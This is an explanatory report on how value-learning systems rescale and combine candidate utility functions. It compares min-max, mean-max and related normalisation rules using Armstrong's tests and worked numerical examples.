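# Normalising utility functions in value learning and the choice of reference outcomes

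## Why utility functions must be rescaled before they are combined

Utility normalisation means rescaling several utility functions by a fixed rule in order to add or compare them. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes, including gambles, and has no unit of its own. Economists faced this problem when they tried to weigh one person's preferences against another's, as did moral philosophers when they asked how to act while unsure which moral theory is right. In AI research, it arises in value learning, where a system infers what people want from data. According to LessWrong's *Value learning*, Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that designers give an agent a pool of possible utility functions, with a probability for each, instead of one function written in advance. Such an agent usually still has several possible functions to consider when it must act, and it needs a common scale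 to combine them. To set that scale, someone has to choose the outcomes that define each function's unit.

### What a utility function leaves open

Suppose a commuter prefers the train to the bus and the bus to walking. We can give walking a utility of 0 and the train a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between a certain seat on the bus and a 60% chance of the train with a 40% chance of walking, the bus has a utility of 0.6. If we instead give walking 10 and the train 30, the bus gets 22, and these numbers represent the same preferences.

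In general, if u represents a person's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any constant b. The expected utility of every gamble changes in the same way, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, state the standard result that preferences satisfying the axioms of rational choice have a utility function that is unique "up to positive affine transformation", meaning a change of this form. Such a change preserves ratios of differences in utility, so the bus lies 60% of the way from walking to the train on either scale.

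Two utility functions alone do not determine the ratio of a utility difference in one to a utility difference in the other. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give the example of Alice, who is comparing coffee with tea, and Bob, who is comparing beer with vodka. The claim that Alice's difference is twice as great as Bob's has no meaning if all we have is their utility functions.

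### Why a plain weighted sum fails

Let a system have two candidates, u and v, with credences p and q, a credence being the probability that a candidate is the right one. The obvious procedure is to score every policy (a complete plan for every situation the agent may meet) by

p·u + q·v

and to follow the policy with the highest score. Now write the same u in other numbers, as a·u + b. The score becomes p·a·u + p·b + q·v. The term p·b is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect the choice. The factor a can, and its effect is exactly that of multiplying the credence p by a. A hundredfold change of unit, which carries no information, moves the decision as far as a hundredfold change in the odds on u, which ought to take strong evidence.

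Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, compare a population of 4 people with an average well-being of 50 to a population of 16 people with an average of 25. The average view, which values a population by its members' average well-being, assigns them 50 and 25. The total view, which adds up their well-being, assigns them 200 and 400. With a credence of one half in each view, the larger population has the higher expected value, by ½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5. But multiplying the average view's values by a million, to 50 million and 25 million, represents that view just as faithfully and gives the smaller population the higher expected value, by about 12.5 million.

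Instead of summing over all the candidate utility functions, a system could act on the most probable one alone. Greaves and Ord reject this policy for moral theories, because an agent with only 10% credence in its most probable theory may then choose an option that it is 90% sure is much worse than another.

If utility functions are combined without rescaling, one candidate function can determine the result on its own. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an otherwise empty universe in which an agent is unsure which moral theory to follow. The agent can create one person with utility 2, a thousand people with utility 1 each, or ten thousand people with utility 0.000001 each. Armstrong considers average utilitarianism, total utilitarianism and an invented "exponential" version, which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the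 population.

| Option | Average | Total | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person at 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 people at 1 | 1 | 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |
| 10,000 people at 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | about 2 × 10³⁰⁰⁴ |

Suppose an agent has 99% credence in average utilitarianism and 1% in total utilitarianism. The single person scores 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 2, and the thousand score 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99. The agent therefore creates the thousand, even though it is almost certain of average utilitarianism, which favours the single person. If 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent of credence then moves from total to exponential utilitarianism, the ten thousand barely-happy people score about 2 × 10²⁹⁰² and the agent creates them instead, although both of the other theories rank them last. Their lead is so large that no ordinary evidence could shift the agent's credences enough to change this choice.

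The numbers in the first two columns depend on a choice of reference, a world with one person in it, which looks neutral because average and total utilitarianism agree about that world. Had Armstrong's agent matched the two theories at a world of a thousand people, every figure in the "Average" column would be a thousand times larger, and the single person would beat the thousand by about 1,980 to 1,000. The single person wins for any matching population above ten. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord make the same point about real decisions, which concern a world of billions. If the theories are matched at one person, total utilitarianism settles almost every decision about population, even for someone who thinks it much less likely than average utilitarianism, whereas average utilitarianism settles them if the theories are matched at 10¹⁰⁰ people.

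A fixed exchange rate is not enough either, if the stakes can grow without limit. On the total view, adding one person with positive well-being b to n people whose average a is higher than b improves the world by b, whatever the size of n. On the average view, it makes the world worse by (a − b)/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows. So for any positive credence in the total view and any fixed rate between the two, there is a population size above which the total view determines whether the weighted sum favours adding the person. Greaves and Ord prove versions of this for several rival theories of population, on the condition that the rate does not vary with population size. They have some sympathy with readers who would take the result as a reason to reject the weighted sum altogether.

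Letting the rate vary raises the question of when to set it. A commenter on Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date* (2019) described a system that sets the rate while it is unsure how large the universe is. The system will later put almost all its effort into total utilitarianism if it learns that the universe is larger than expected, and almost none if it learns that the universe is smaller. Armstrong tried a separate rate for each possible size, which gives total utilitarianism less weight in large universes and more in small ones, but left the problem open.

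### Reference outcomes and the normaliser

Most of the proposed repairs share one form. For each candidate u, pick an upper reference outcome and a lower one, and divide u by the gap between them:

û = u / N(u), where N(u) = u(upper) − u(lower).

Each candidate utility function u is divided by its normaliser, N(u). Rewriting u as a·u + b also multiplies N(u) by a, so the factor cancels and only a constant remains. The decision therefore no longer depends on which version of u was written down. A candidate with a large normaliser gets little weight because its values are divided by a larger number. If u gives every policy the same value, the division is impossible, but such a candidate has no bearing on the choice and Armstrong leaves it out.

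A reference outcome may be a policy or a lottery over policies, and it may differ between candidate utility functions. The upper reference for a candidate u is often the best policy under u. The lower reference may be the worst policy under u (min-max normalisation), the average policy (mean-max) or a lottery over the candidates' optimal policies (random-dictator). Other proposals use two everyday outcomes as the references, such as having an extra dollar and not having it.

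In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), Armstrong interprets each of these gaps, N(u), as the most that an agent with utility function u would pay to get the upper reference in a game where the lower one happens by default. Under min-max normalisation, the agent pays to stop a nemesis who wants to make u as small as possible and would otherwise control every decision. Under mean-max, it pays to avoid a policy chosen at random. As one commenter explained, paying here means accepting something bad by the standard of u outside the game to get a better result inside it.

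Variance normalisation divides u by its standard deviation across the options. The standard deviation depends on the squares of utilities, and Armstrong could not find a swap of one outcome for another that would change utility by that amount.

Describing the value of a change as a price can mislead, because each utility function measures that value in its own units. A value of 10 under u and a value of 2 under v are therefore no more comparable than the utilities were. A normalisation rule stipulates that the two values count as equal. The price interpretation does make clear what is being equated, so a reader can ask whether that is reasonable. Assuming that escaping a nemesis is worth the same under every candidate utility function is different from assuming that a dollar is.

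Armstrong's game also gives an agent a motive to misstate its price, a problem he calls unavoidable in bargaining. This motive matters less when the candidate utility functions are hypotheses inside one system, though the people who supply the data may still have it.

A normaliser fixes the unit of a utility function but not its zero point. This is enough for a weighted sum, because adding a constant to a candidate utility function shifts every policy's score equally. The zero point matters if a system instead maximises the worst score across its candidates, because moving one candidate's zero can change which score is worst.

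Normalisation rules also differ in their inputs. Armstrong calls a normalisation individual if N(u) depends only on u, and collective if it may also depend on the other candidates and their credences. Min-max, mean-max and variance normalisation are individual. Random-dictator normalisation is collective, because its lower reference is a lottery over all the candidates' favourites. Under a collective rule, discovering a new candidate can change the exchange rate between the existing ones, even if nothing new has been learned about them. This cannot happen under an individual rule.

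Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three possible aims for a rule of this kind. It might describe how the stakes under different theories really compare. It might set aside the true comparison, if there is one, so that a theory with enormous stakes does not determine every decision. Or it might supply a common scale where no true comparison exists. They judge rules by the "principle of equal say", which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence in some sense. They also record the objection that one can be unfair to a person but hardly to a theory, and that if a decision is trivial according to a theory, perhaps the theory's weight should be small. This objection has some force for value learning, because a person may really care little about the matter on which two candidate utility functions differ, and a rule that gives each the same influence will hide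 that.

In what Armstrong describes as the clear and easy case, everything is exactly symmetric, with two equally likely candidate utility functions that are mirror images of each other. All the individual normalisation rules he knows of give the same answer here, but they can disagree when the symmetry is broken.

### Three tests for a rule

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding or removing an option nobody chooses never changes the ranking of the others. Armstrong notes that a normalisation can meet this condition only if it makes the decision depend on a single candidate utility function or sometimes picks a policy that every candidate ranks below the same alternative. The same limitation applies to immunity to lying. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* therefore scores the individual rules on milder tests, three of which matter here.

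- **Negation.** The rule should treat u and −u alike, so that N(−u) = N(u). A candidate on which some project is good and a candidate on which it is bad to exactly the same degree should get equal weight.
- **Duplicates.** If every candidate gives two policies the same value, deleting one of them should leave the weights as they were. Pressing a button with the left hand or the right may be one option or two, depending on who writes the list. Armstrong thinks the test less pressing if the policies come with a measure of how much each counts, presumably because a duplicate can then share the original's portion.
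- **Irrelevant details.** Suppose the agent will learn, before it acts, whether the light of a distant star is slightly redder or slightly bluer than expected, and no candidate assigns any importance to this. A rule passes if treating the two cases as one leaves the weights unchanged.

A rule that averages over policies may fail the third test. A policy specifies an action for every case, so an agent with four possible actions has four policies if it ignores the star and sixteen if it does not, and the extra twelve may change the average. Armstrong distinguishes a weak form of the test, where the irrelevant detail is all the agent will learn, from a strong form, where the agent may also find itself in a world that differs in ways that affect utility under the candidate functions. If a rule fails the strong form, a modeller cannot safely leave the star out of the model.

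### A four-policy example

The numerical example used from here on is original to this report. In it, a system gives equal credence to two candidate utility functions, u and v, and can follow one of four policies.

| Policy | u | v | Score, u + r·v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 10 + 2r |
| B | 8 | 5 | 8 + 5r |
| C | 4 | 10 | 4 + 10r |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2r |

Policy A is best under u, and policy C is best under v. Policy B is a compromise between them. Policy D is never worth choosing, but it still affects the scale under some normalisation rules.

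After normalisation, a policy's score is ½·u/N(u) + ½·v/N(v). Multiplying every score by the positive number 2N(u) doesn't change how policies rank, and it turns the score into u + r·v, where r = N(u)/N(v). The normalisation rule therefore affects the ranking only through r, and a larger r gives more weight to v.

The thresholds follow from comparing the policies in pairs. A beats B when 10 + 2r > 8 + 5r, or r < 2/3. B beats C when 8 + 5r > 4 + 10r, or r < 4/5. A and C tie at r = 3/4, but this does not affect the choice because each scores 11.5 there and B scores 11.75. D always scores 10 less than A. The system therefore chooses A when r is below 2/3, B when r is between 2/3 and 4/5, and C when r is above 4/5. At each threshold, the two neighbouring policies tie.

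If the system adds the numbers as they stand, r is 1 and it chooses C. Doubling every value of u does not change what u represents, but if the system then adds without rescaling, it chooses A, which scores 22 against 21 for B and 18 for C. A proper normaliser prevents this because N(u) doubles along with u. With unequal credences p for u and q for v, the same thresholds apply to r·q/p.

The philosopher Isaac Levi would not settle on one value of r. On his view, as London and Mohseni describe it, an agent that cannot reconcile its values should consider every possible weighting of them and rule out only the acts that no weighting supports. It may then use any further values it has to choose among the rest. Here that removes D and keeps A, B and C, which are all the policies involved in the conflict between u and v over which is best. An agent with no further values would still have to pick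 one of the three.

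## Min-max normalisation, from the worst policy to the best

Min-max normalisation divides each candidate utility function by the gap between the best and the worst policy under it:

N(u) = max u(π) − min u(π).

Here u(π) is the expected utility of following the policy π, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all policies available to the agent. Many authors also subtract the minimum, so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. They call this zero-one normalisation. Subtracting the minimum doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks policies, but it makes the scale easier to read. A policy at 0.7 is 70% of the way from the worst policy to the best.

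In *Synthesising divergent preferences* (2019), Armstrong applies the rule to an imagined person with a vague preference for total utilitarianism, some egalitarian preferences and a stock of examples from history and fiction. If the weights are similar, he expects the combined function to favour worlds that do fairly well on all three. A commenter doubted this for functions that are linear in the resources spent on them. After normalisation, two such functions each have a range of 1, so if they compete for the same resources, a system with credences of 51% and 49% gives everything to the first. Armstrong agreed and said a soft minimum, which favours the candidate doing worst, would work better than a sum.

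### From adding up people to weighing theories

Economists call the interpersonal version of the rule relative utilitarianism. It scales each person's utility function to run from 0 to 1, then adds the results. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weaker versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable-looking requirements. Their main change was to weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives so that the social ranking can respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another. Relative utilitarianism is then the only rule that meets all the conditions.

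Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, measure strength of preference using gambles between a person's best and worst outcomes. The commuter in the first section was indifferent between the bus and a gamble with a 60% chance of the train and a 40% chance of walking. Her preference for the train over the bus therefore has a strength of 0.4, because replacing that gamble with the train adds 0.4 to her chance of the best outcome.

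Their derivation starts from a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If individual and social preferences all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society follows any unanimous preference, then society ranks options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. Karni and Weymark then consider a choice between two lotteries that matters to only two people, one of whom prefers the first exactly as strongly as the other prefers the second. They argue that impartiality requires society to be indifferent. If the strength is s and the weights are w₁ and w₂, then w₁·s − w₂·s = 0, so the weights are equal. The same holds for every pair of people.

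Much of the conclusion is already assumed in the measure of strength, which runs from 0 to 1 for everyone. Karni and Weymark admit that their arguments for this measure are contentious. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins in treating equal capacity for satisfaction as an ethical principle, without claiming that people really have equal capacities. The principle has some appeal as a way to treat people as equals, but much less when applied to hypotheses about what one person wants, because hypotheses can hardly be treated unfairly. Even economists disagree about the scale. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, it has appeared in the literature many times and critics have attacked it almost as often.

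Ted Lockhart proposed much the same rule for moral uncertainty in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). Under his principle of equity among moral theories, an agent facing a choice treats the highest value of any option as equal across all the theories it takes seriously, and does the same with the lowest value. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objected that this treats theories equally even when far more is at stake in the choice according to one theory than another. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, also argued that the principle is arbitrary, makes the ranking of two actions depend on what else is available, and can lead to inconsistent values and to courses of action that are worse than an available alternative.

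The inconsistency arises because Lockhart recomputes the range for each choice. In the four-policy example, a choice between A and B alone has a range of 2 under u and 3 under v, so one unit of u counts for as much as 1.5 units of v. When all four policies are available, the ranges are 10 and 8, so one unit of u counts for as much as 0.8 units of v.

An agent that changes its exchange rate in this way can act against every theory it believes in. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, shows that several approaches to moral uncertainty, including maximising expected normalised value, sometimes recommend a series of choices that is worse by the standard of every theory than the opposite series. An invented case shows how this can happen with two equally likely candidates:

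| Choice | Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| First | Accept | 1 | −10 |
| First | Wreck | 0 | −30 |
| Second | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Accept | −10 | 1 |
| Second | Wreck | −30 | 0 |

In the first choice, the range is 1 under u and 30 under v. Accepting gains the whole range of u and loses only a third of the range of v, so the agent accepts. The second choice is the same with u and v swapped, so the agent accepts again. It ends up with −9 under both candidates, whereas refusing twice would have given it 0 under both.

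Computing the range once, over complete policies, avoids this. A policy covers both choices, and the range of total utility is 31 under each candidate, so the agent compares a gain of 1 with a loss of 10 on the same scale and refuses both times. This is a good reason to define min-max over policies, as Armstrong does. Defining it this way doesn't address Sepielli's complaint about unequal stakes, and it requires the agent to settle the range before it begins.

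### Why min-max passes the three tests

Min-max normalisation passes the negation test because the best policy under −u is the worst under u and vice versa, so the gap between them is the same. It is also unaffected by duplicate policies, because deleting one of two equivalent policies leaves the other in place, so the maximum and minimum don't change.

The test of irrelevant details needs a short proof, which Armstrong sketches in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. Suppose an agent may be in world 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and will learn which before it acts. Worlds 2 and 3 differ only in the colour of a distant star. A policy consists of a separate plan for each world, and the agent can pick each plan without regard to the others. The best policy under u therefore uses the best plan in every world:

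max u = p₁·M₁ + p₂·M₂ + p₃·M₃,

where M₁ is the highest expected utility that the agent can get in world 1, and so on. Since no candidate assigns any importance to the star, M₂ and M₃ are equal, and the sum is p₁·M₁ + (p₂ + p₃)·M₂. That is the maximum for a model with a single world in place of worlds 2 and 3. The same reasoning applies to the minimum, so N(u) does not change. World 1 may differ from the others in ways that matter, so the proof covers the strong form of the test as well as the weak one.

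Armstrong calls min-max the "dumbest" of the five individual rules he compares, yet it is the only one that passes every test. He was less enthusiastic in *Synthesising divergent preferences*, where he wrote that min-max has no particularly nice properties, but that no other normalisation does either. Both remarks are fair, because the tests check whether the weights change with how a modeller describes the options, and a rule can do well on them even if its reference outcomes make little sense.

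### The range as a measure of regret

Work on reward learning gives a more substantive reason to use the gap between the best and the worst policy. A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and the value of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from following it. The regret of a policy is the value the agent loses by following it instead of the best one. Regret means little on its own because doubling every reward also doubles the regret, so we need something to compare it with.

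A reward function can be arbitrarily large, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared rewards, while the gap between its best and worst policies is arbitrarily small. Size is therefore a poor scale for judging how much a policy loses, though it is an obvious choice. For example, a household robot might get a reward of 100 when it rains, −100 when it stays dry, and 1 more if it shuts the window. The robot cannot change the weather, so its best and worst policies differ by 1. A policy that shuts the window only a tenth of the time loses 0.9, which is tiny next to 100 but is 90% of the reward the robot can affect.

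This matters for measures of the distance between two reward functions, which researchers use to judge whether a learned function is close enough to the true one. One such measure, EPIC, guarantees that a small distance means a small regret, but its bound on regret multiplies the distance by the size of the reward function. If the function is large and the gap between its worst and best policies is small, the bound may exceed the gap, and then it guarantees nothing. EPIC does not limit regret as a share of the gap, which is what a designer would want to limit.

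Min-max normalisation fits this view of regret exactly. The share of the range that a policy π loses under u is (max u − u(π)) / N(u), and a system that maximises the credence-weighted sum of min-max normalised utilities also minimises the credence-weighted average of these shares. The argument from reward learning only supports comparing losses under a single reward function with what is at stake under that function. Treating a 10% loss under u as equal to a 10% loss under v is a further step, and Sepielli's objection about unequal stakes still applies to it.

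### A policy that nobody would follow

In the four-policy example, the range is 10 under u, from D to A, and 8 under v. The ratio r = N(u)/N(v) is therefore 1.25, and the system chooses C. No candidate favours D, which is worse than B and C under both functions and no better than A under either. Yet if we delete D, the worst policy under u becomes C, the range of u shrinks to 6, r falls to 0.75 and the system chooses B. The share of the range lost under each candidate shows why:

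| Policy | Loss under v | Loss under u, with D | Average, with D | Loss under u, without D | Average, without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 62.5% | 20% | 41.3% | 33.3% | 47.9% |
| C | 0% | 60% | 30% | 100% | 50% |
| D | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | – |

When D is on the list, it is the worst policy under u, and C loses only 60% of the range between the best policy's utility and D's. Removing D makes C the worst policy, so C then loses the whole range even though its utility is still 4.

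If we put D back and add a policy E, worth 0 under u and −6 under v, the system chooses A. This is because v then ranges from −6 for E to 10 for C, a gap of 16, so r falls to 0.625. Any of the three serious policies can therefore win, depending on which hopeless ones the modeller includes.

Dhillon and Mertens reply that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. To say that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x, we must know how both compare x and y with other alternatives. The example supports this. If only A and B are available, A is the best policy under u and the worst under v, B is the reverse, and they tie. B and C tie in the same way, as do A and C. If the ranking of a pair could never depend on a third option, all three would also tie when all are available. But B is the best compromise of the three, and the system can rank it above A only by taking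 C into account.

This is a convincing case for letting C affect the comparison of A and B, but not for D, which nobody has a reason to want. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong reports that he and his co-workers considered requiring the weights to stay the same when the agent drops every policy that some other policy beats. That would remove D and leave r at 0.75. It would also make the rule collective, since whether a policy is beaten depends on all the candidates. But extreme policies could still change the weights. Suppose the agent has A, B and C, and gains a policy F worth 10.1 under u and −100 under v. No other policy beats F, because F is slightly better than all of them under u. The range of v now runs from −100 for F to 10 for C, a gap of 110, so r drops to about 0.06 and the system switches from B to A, even though it would never choose F.

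### Extortion and remote possibilities

Armstrong himself doubts min-max because it measures the distance from "perfect dystopia" to "perfect utopia", and he sees no clear reason why the dystopia should matter. He also suspects that it exposes an agent to extortion. He doesn't explain how, but a threat could work by changing the range of u. Suppose that D is at first worth 4 under u, so that r is 0.75 and the system chooses B. An outsider who wants it to choose C announces that if the system ever follows D, he will reduce D's utility under u to 0. The range of u is now 10, r is 1.25 and the system chooses C. The outsider won't have to carry out the threat, since the system was never going to follow D.

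In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong sets extortion aside because an agent unsure of its own utility function has only itself as an opponent. This argument covers threats between the candidate utility functions, but not threats from an outsider who can change what the worst policy would lead to.

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* objected that min-max lets extremely remote counterfactuals determine behaviour, and thought it saner to give an extra dollar the same value under every candidate utility function. The commenter also noted that min-max gives overwhelming weight to a theory on which nothing very bad can happen. If the best and worst policies under some candidate differ by a thousandth of a unit, min-max multiplies that candidate's values by a thousand. This is harmless if the unit was arbitrary, but wrong if the person really cares little about the difference.

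Armstrong replied that the extremes are expected utilities given a policy, so they are less extreme than the utilities of the best and worst possible outcomes. If the worst imaginable outcome is worth −1,000,000 and no policy can make it more than one-in-a-million likely, it lowers the minimum by only about 1. Outcomes that no policy can bring about don't affect the range, so a modeller can't rig the weights by listing impossible outcomes that one theory rates as extremely good or bad, which was a worry raised under *Intertheoretic utility comparison*.

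How much this helps depends on how powerful the agent is. The worst policy available to a person with an ordinary job is a bad life and perhaps a serious crime, but the worst available to a system that can reshape the world may come close to the worst imaginable outcome, in which case the reply helps little. A powerful system would also have to estimate the value of untried policies, and any error in judging the best and worst of them would directly affect the weights. Finding those extremes is difficult too. Another commenter noted that listing all possible policies is often infeasible, and that an adversary may be able to exploit the way a system lists them.

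### Whose powers set the range

A commenter on *Synthesising divergent preferences* asked Armstrong whether the best policy should be limited to what a human could realistically carry out. Armstrong first said that either choice would do, but the commenter showed that the two lead to very different weights. Total hedonic utilitarianism values the total amount of pleasure minus suffering, and an agent with unlimited powers could convert the whole universe into pleasure or into pain. A human might control one eight-billionth of the universe, so removing human limits multiplies the range by 8 billion. For a candidate utility function with strongly diminishing returns, taking over the universe might be only 2 or 100 times as good as what a human can do.

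A candidate with a larger range gets a smaller weight. The choice between realistic and unlimited powers changes the relative weight of the two candidates by more than any plausible difference in credence could offset. The factor is 80 million if the second figure is 100, and 4 billion if it is 2.

The commenter also asked whether the standard for realistic powers should be the person whose values the system is learning, a typical human or the most capable human alive. Armstrong withdrew his earlier answer and chose the first, so the range runs from the worst to the best that person could do while everyone else acts as they would have anyway. The commenter objected that this makes little sense, because an AI could then infer different values from two people who differ only in how capable they are.

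In reply, Armstrong said that the range is supposed to measure how much difference it makes, under u, whether this human opposes u or champions it, and that we should include the full effect. If the human is about to program an AI, the effect is huge. This is consistent, but it undoes much of the restriction to human powers. The people whose values matter most to the design of an AI are often those about to deploy it, and for them a human-realistic range already includes whatever the AI can do. The 80-million-fold difference would then separate someone who is about to launch the system from a neighbour with the same values who is not.

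### When to compute the range

The same commenter asked whether a system should repeat the normalisation as it learns more about the universe. Armstrong answered that the process is "completely time-inconsistent", so the system should do it once, at a particular time. The commenter objected that people will almost certainly regret the result, and that this suggests something is wrong with the idea.

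Armstrong thought that every normalisation based on differences in future expected value has this feature. He gave the example of a function u that will settle at 0 or 1 within a day, after which it can change by at most 10⁻¹⁰. A second function, v, is 1 if the person performs the same action every day for ten years and 0 otherwise. Today both have a range of about 1. In two days, if the person has kept up the daily action, v will still have a range of 1, but the range of u will have shrunk to about 10⁻¹⁰. A system that normalises then will give the remaining range of u as much importance as the whole range of v. It will have multiplied the weight of u by about ten billion, even though u can barely change any more.

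Normalising once avoids that absurdity, but it leaves open which moment to use. One might pick an idealised moment in the past, behind a sort of veil of ignorance, though Armstrong observed that this is still picking a time. He also considered turning each function into examples and asking how strongly people approve or disapprove of them, but rejected this because people's reactions barely change with the size of the stakes. The commenter preferred to keep options open and treat any fixed rule as second best. Under *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a commenter suggested giving each theory a share of the resources for now and leaving most of the bargaining between them until the problem is better understood.

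### The size of the universe

The difficulty about timing is most serious when the stakes under one candidate depend on a fact that the system has yet to learn. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, raised the case from the first section in which the system doesn't know how large the universe is. His argument goes back to *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (Dai, 2014), which imagines Tom, a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present, and Eve, an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. They think it equally likely that the universe can support a vast amount of computation, and so of life, or a far smaller amount. They agree that if the universe turns out to be small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, and if it turns out to be large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Tom accepts because resources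 are worth so much more to him in the large universe.

Dai then applies this to a single person who is unsure of her moral views. He uses Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's moral parliament, a model in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Delegates who care about the far future would trade away their votes in a small universe for more votes in a large one, so they will have given up their influence if our universe turns out to be small.

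Normalisation leads to the same result with no bargaining at all. Suppose the gap between the best and the worst policy under total utilitarianism is 1 in a small universe and 1,000 in a large one, and that the system thinks the two equally likely. Then

N = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1,000 = 500.5.

A second candidate with a gap of 1 in either case always has a normalised gap of 1. If the system learns that the universe is small, the normalised gap under total utilitarianism is 1/500.5, or about 0.002, so total utilitarianism has almost no influence on the system's choices. If the universe is large, the normalised gap is 1,000/500.5, or about 2, and total utilitarianism has about twice the influence of the second candidate.

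The second half of the objection is more serious when the large universe is less likely than even odds. If its probability were one in a thousand, N would be 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000, or about 2, and on learning that the universe is large the system would give total utilitarianism about 500 times the influence of the other candidate. Unlikely discoveries therefore have the greatest effect on the balance between candidates, although they carry no information about which candidate is right.

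Some readers may accept this. Tom and Eve both expected to gain from their deal, and in the comments on his post Dai warned that forbidding such trades has a price: an agent may end up choosing an option that each of its theories ranks no higher than another. Armstrong's alternative in *Best utility normalisation method to date* runs into just this problem. He suggested computing a separate normaliser for each possible size x,

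N(u, x) = E(u | best policy, x) − E(u | lower reference, x),

where E stands for expected utility and, under min-max, the lower reference is the worst policy. In the example, the system divides total utilitarianism by 1 in the small universe and by 1,000 in the large one. Its normalised gap is 1 in both, and learning the size no longer changes the balance.

The drawback, as Armstrong noted, is that averaging the separately normalised values over the possible sizes does not produce a rescaled version of the original function. A happy life now counts for a thousand times as much in a small universe as in a large one, contrary to total utilitarianism. Suppose the system must choose, before it learns the size, between a project that gains 0.5 units if the universe is small and one that gains 100 units if it is large. Under total utilitarianism the expected gains are 0.25 and 50, so the second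 project is 200 times as good. With separate normalisers they become ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 and ½ × 100/1,000 = 0.05, so the system prefers the first, even if every other candidate gives the two projects equal value.

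## Mean-max and random-dictator normalisation, from an expected policy to the best

Mean-max normalisation keeps the best policy as the upper reference but replaces the worst policy with the average one:

N(u) = max u(π) − mean u(π).

The mean is the expected utility of a policy drawn at random. All policies are equally likely unless the modeller gives some a higher probability, for instance because they are simpler. The rule does not solve the problem of not knowing the universe's size, but one catastrophic policy lowers the mean over many policies much less than it lowers the minimum.

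Armstrong gives two reasons for the rule. One appears in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, where he writes that the rule appeals to him most because the job of an agent with a single utility function is to move the world from a random outcome to the best one. That description involves the average policy and the best policy, but not the worst.

His other reason concerns the value of information. An agent that knew nothing about its own utility function would have no reason to prefer any policy, so it might as well pick one at random. If it then learned the function, it could follow the best policy. The gap in utility between the two is how much learning the function is worth to the agent. This describes a value-learning system only loosely, because such a system has already narrowed the possibilities to a few candidates and would not act at random while unsure between them.

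Mean-max averages over policies, but it still passes the test of irrelevant details. In the distant star example, for either colour of the star, each of the agent's four actions appears in four of the sixteen policies, so the average over the sixteen equals the average over the original four. The maximum also stays the same. However, mean-max fails the tests of negation and duplicates.

### The smiling worlds

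Armstrong shows what failing the negation test involves with a hundred people and 101 possible worlds, one for each number n of people who are smiling. Someone thinks that more smiles make a world better, but also finds it creepy when almost everybody smiles. Armstrong writes these preferences as

U₁ = 2n − 100 and U₂ = 2 × min(94 − n, 0).

U₁ rises from −100 when nobody smiles to 100 when everybody does. U₂ is 0 for up to 94 smiles, then drops by 2 with each further smile, reaching −12 at 100.

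The average of U₁ over the 101 worlds is 0, so its normaliser is 100. The values of U₂ from 95 smiles upwards are −2, −4, −6, −8, −10 and −12, which sum to −42, so its average is −42/101 and its normaliser is 0 − (−42/101) = 42/101, or about 0.42. After normalisation, each extra smile adds 2/100 = 0.02 to U₁, and each smile beyond 94 subtracts 2 ÷ (42/101), or about 4.8, from U₂. If the two functions have equal weight, their total rises slowly up to 94 smiles and then falls steeply, so the best world has 94 smiles.

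U₂ keeps its influence even with a tiny weight. If U₁ has weight 1 and U₂ has weight w, the gain and the loss from a smile beyond 94 balance when

w × 101/21 = 1/50, or w = 21/5050.

This is about 0.004. Above this threshold the optimum stays at 94, and below it the optimum jumps to a hundred and U₂ has no effect at all. Because both functions change by 2 per smile in the region that matters, the threshold under any rule is simply the normaliser of U₂ divided by that of U₁:

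| Rule | N(U₁) | N(U₂) | Weight at which U₂ starts to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Min-max | 200 | 12 | 0.06 |
| Mean-max | 100 | 0.42 | 0.004 |

If both preferences are reversed, so that smiles are bad but near-universal smiling is good, the normaliser of −U₁ is still 100. The best value of −U₂ is 12 and its average is 42/101, so its normaliser is 12 − 42/101 = 1170/101, or about 11.6, which is 28 times the normaliser of U₂. With equal weights, a world without smiles scores 1 and a world of a hundred smiles scores about 0.04, so the system chooses no smiles and −U₂ has no influence on the choice. For the two worlds to score equally, −U₂ would need a weight of 585/303, or nearly twice that of −U₁.

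The difference arises because most worlds are fine under U₂ and a few are bad, so the average of U₂ is very close to its maximum. Under −U₂, those few worlds become the best ones and most others are poor, so the average is far below the maximum.

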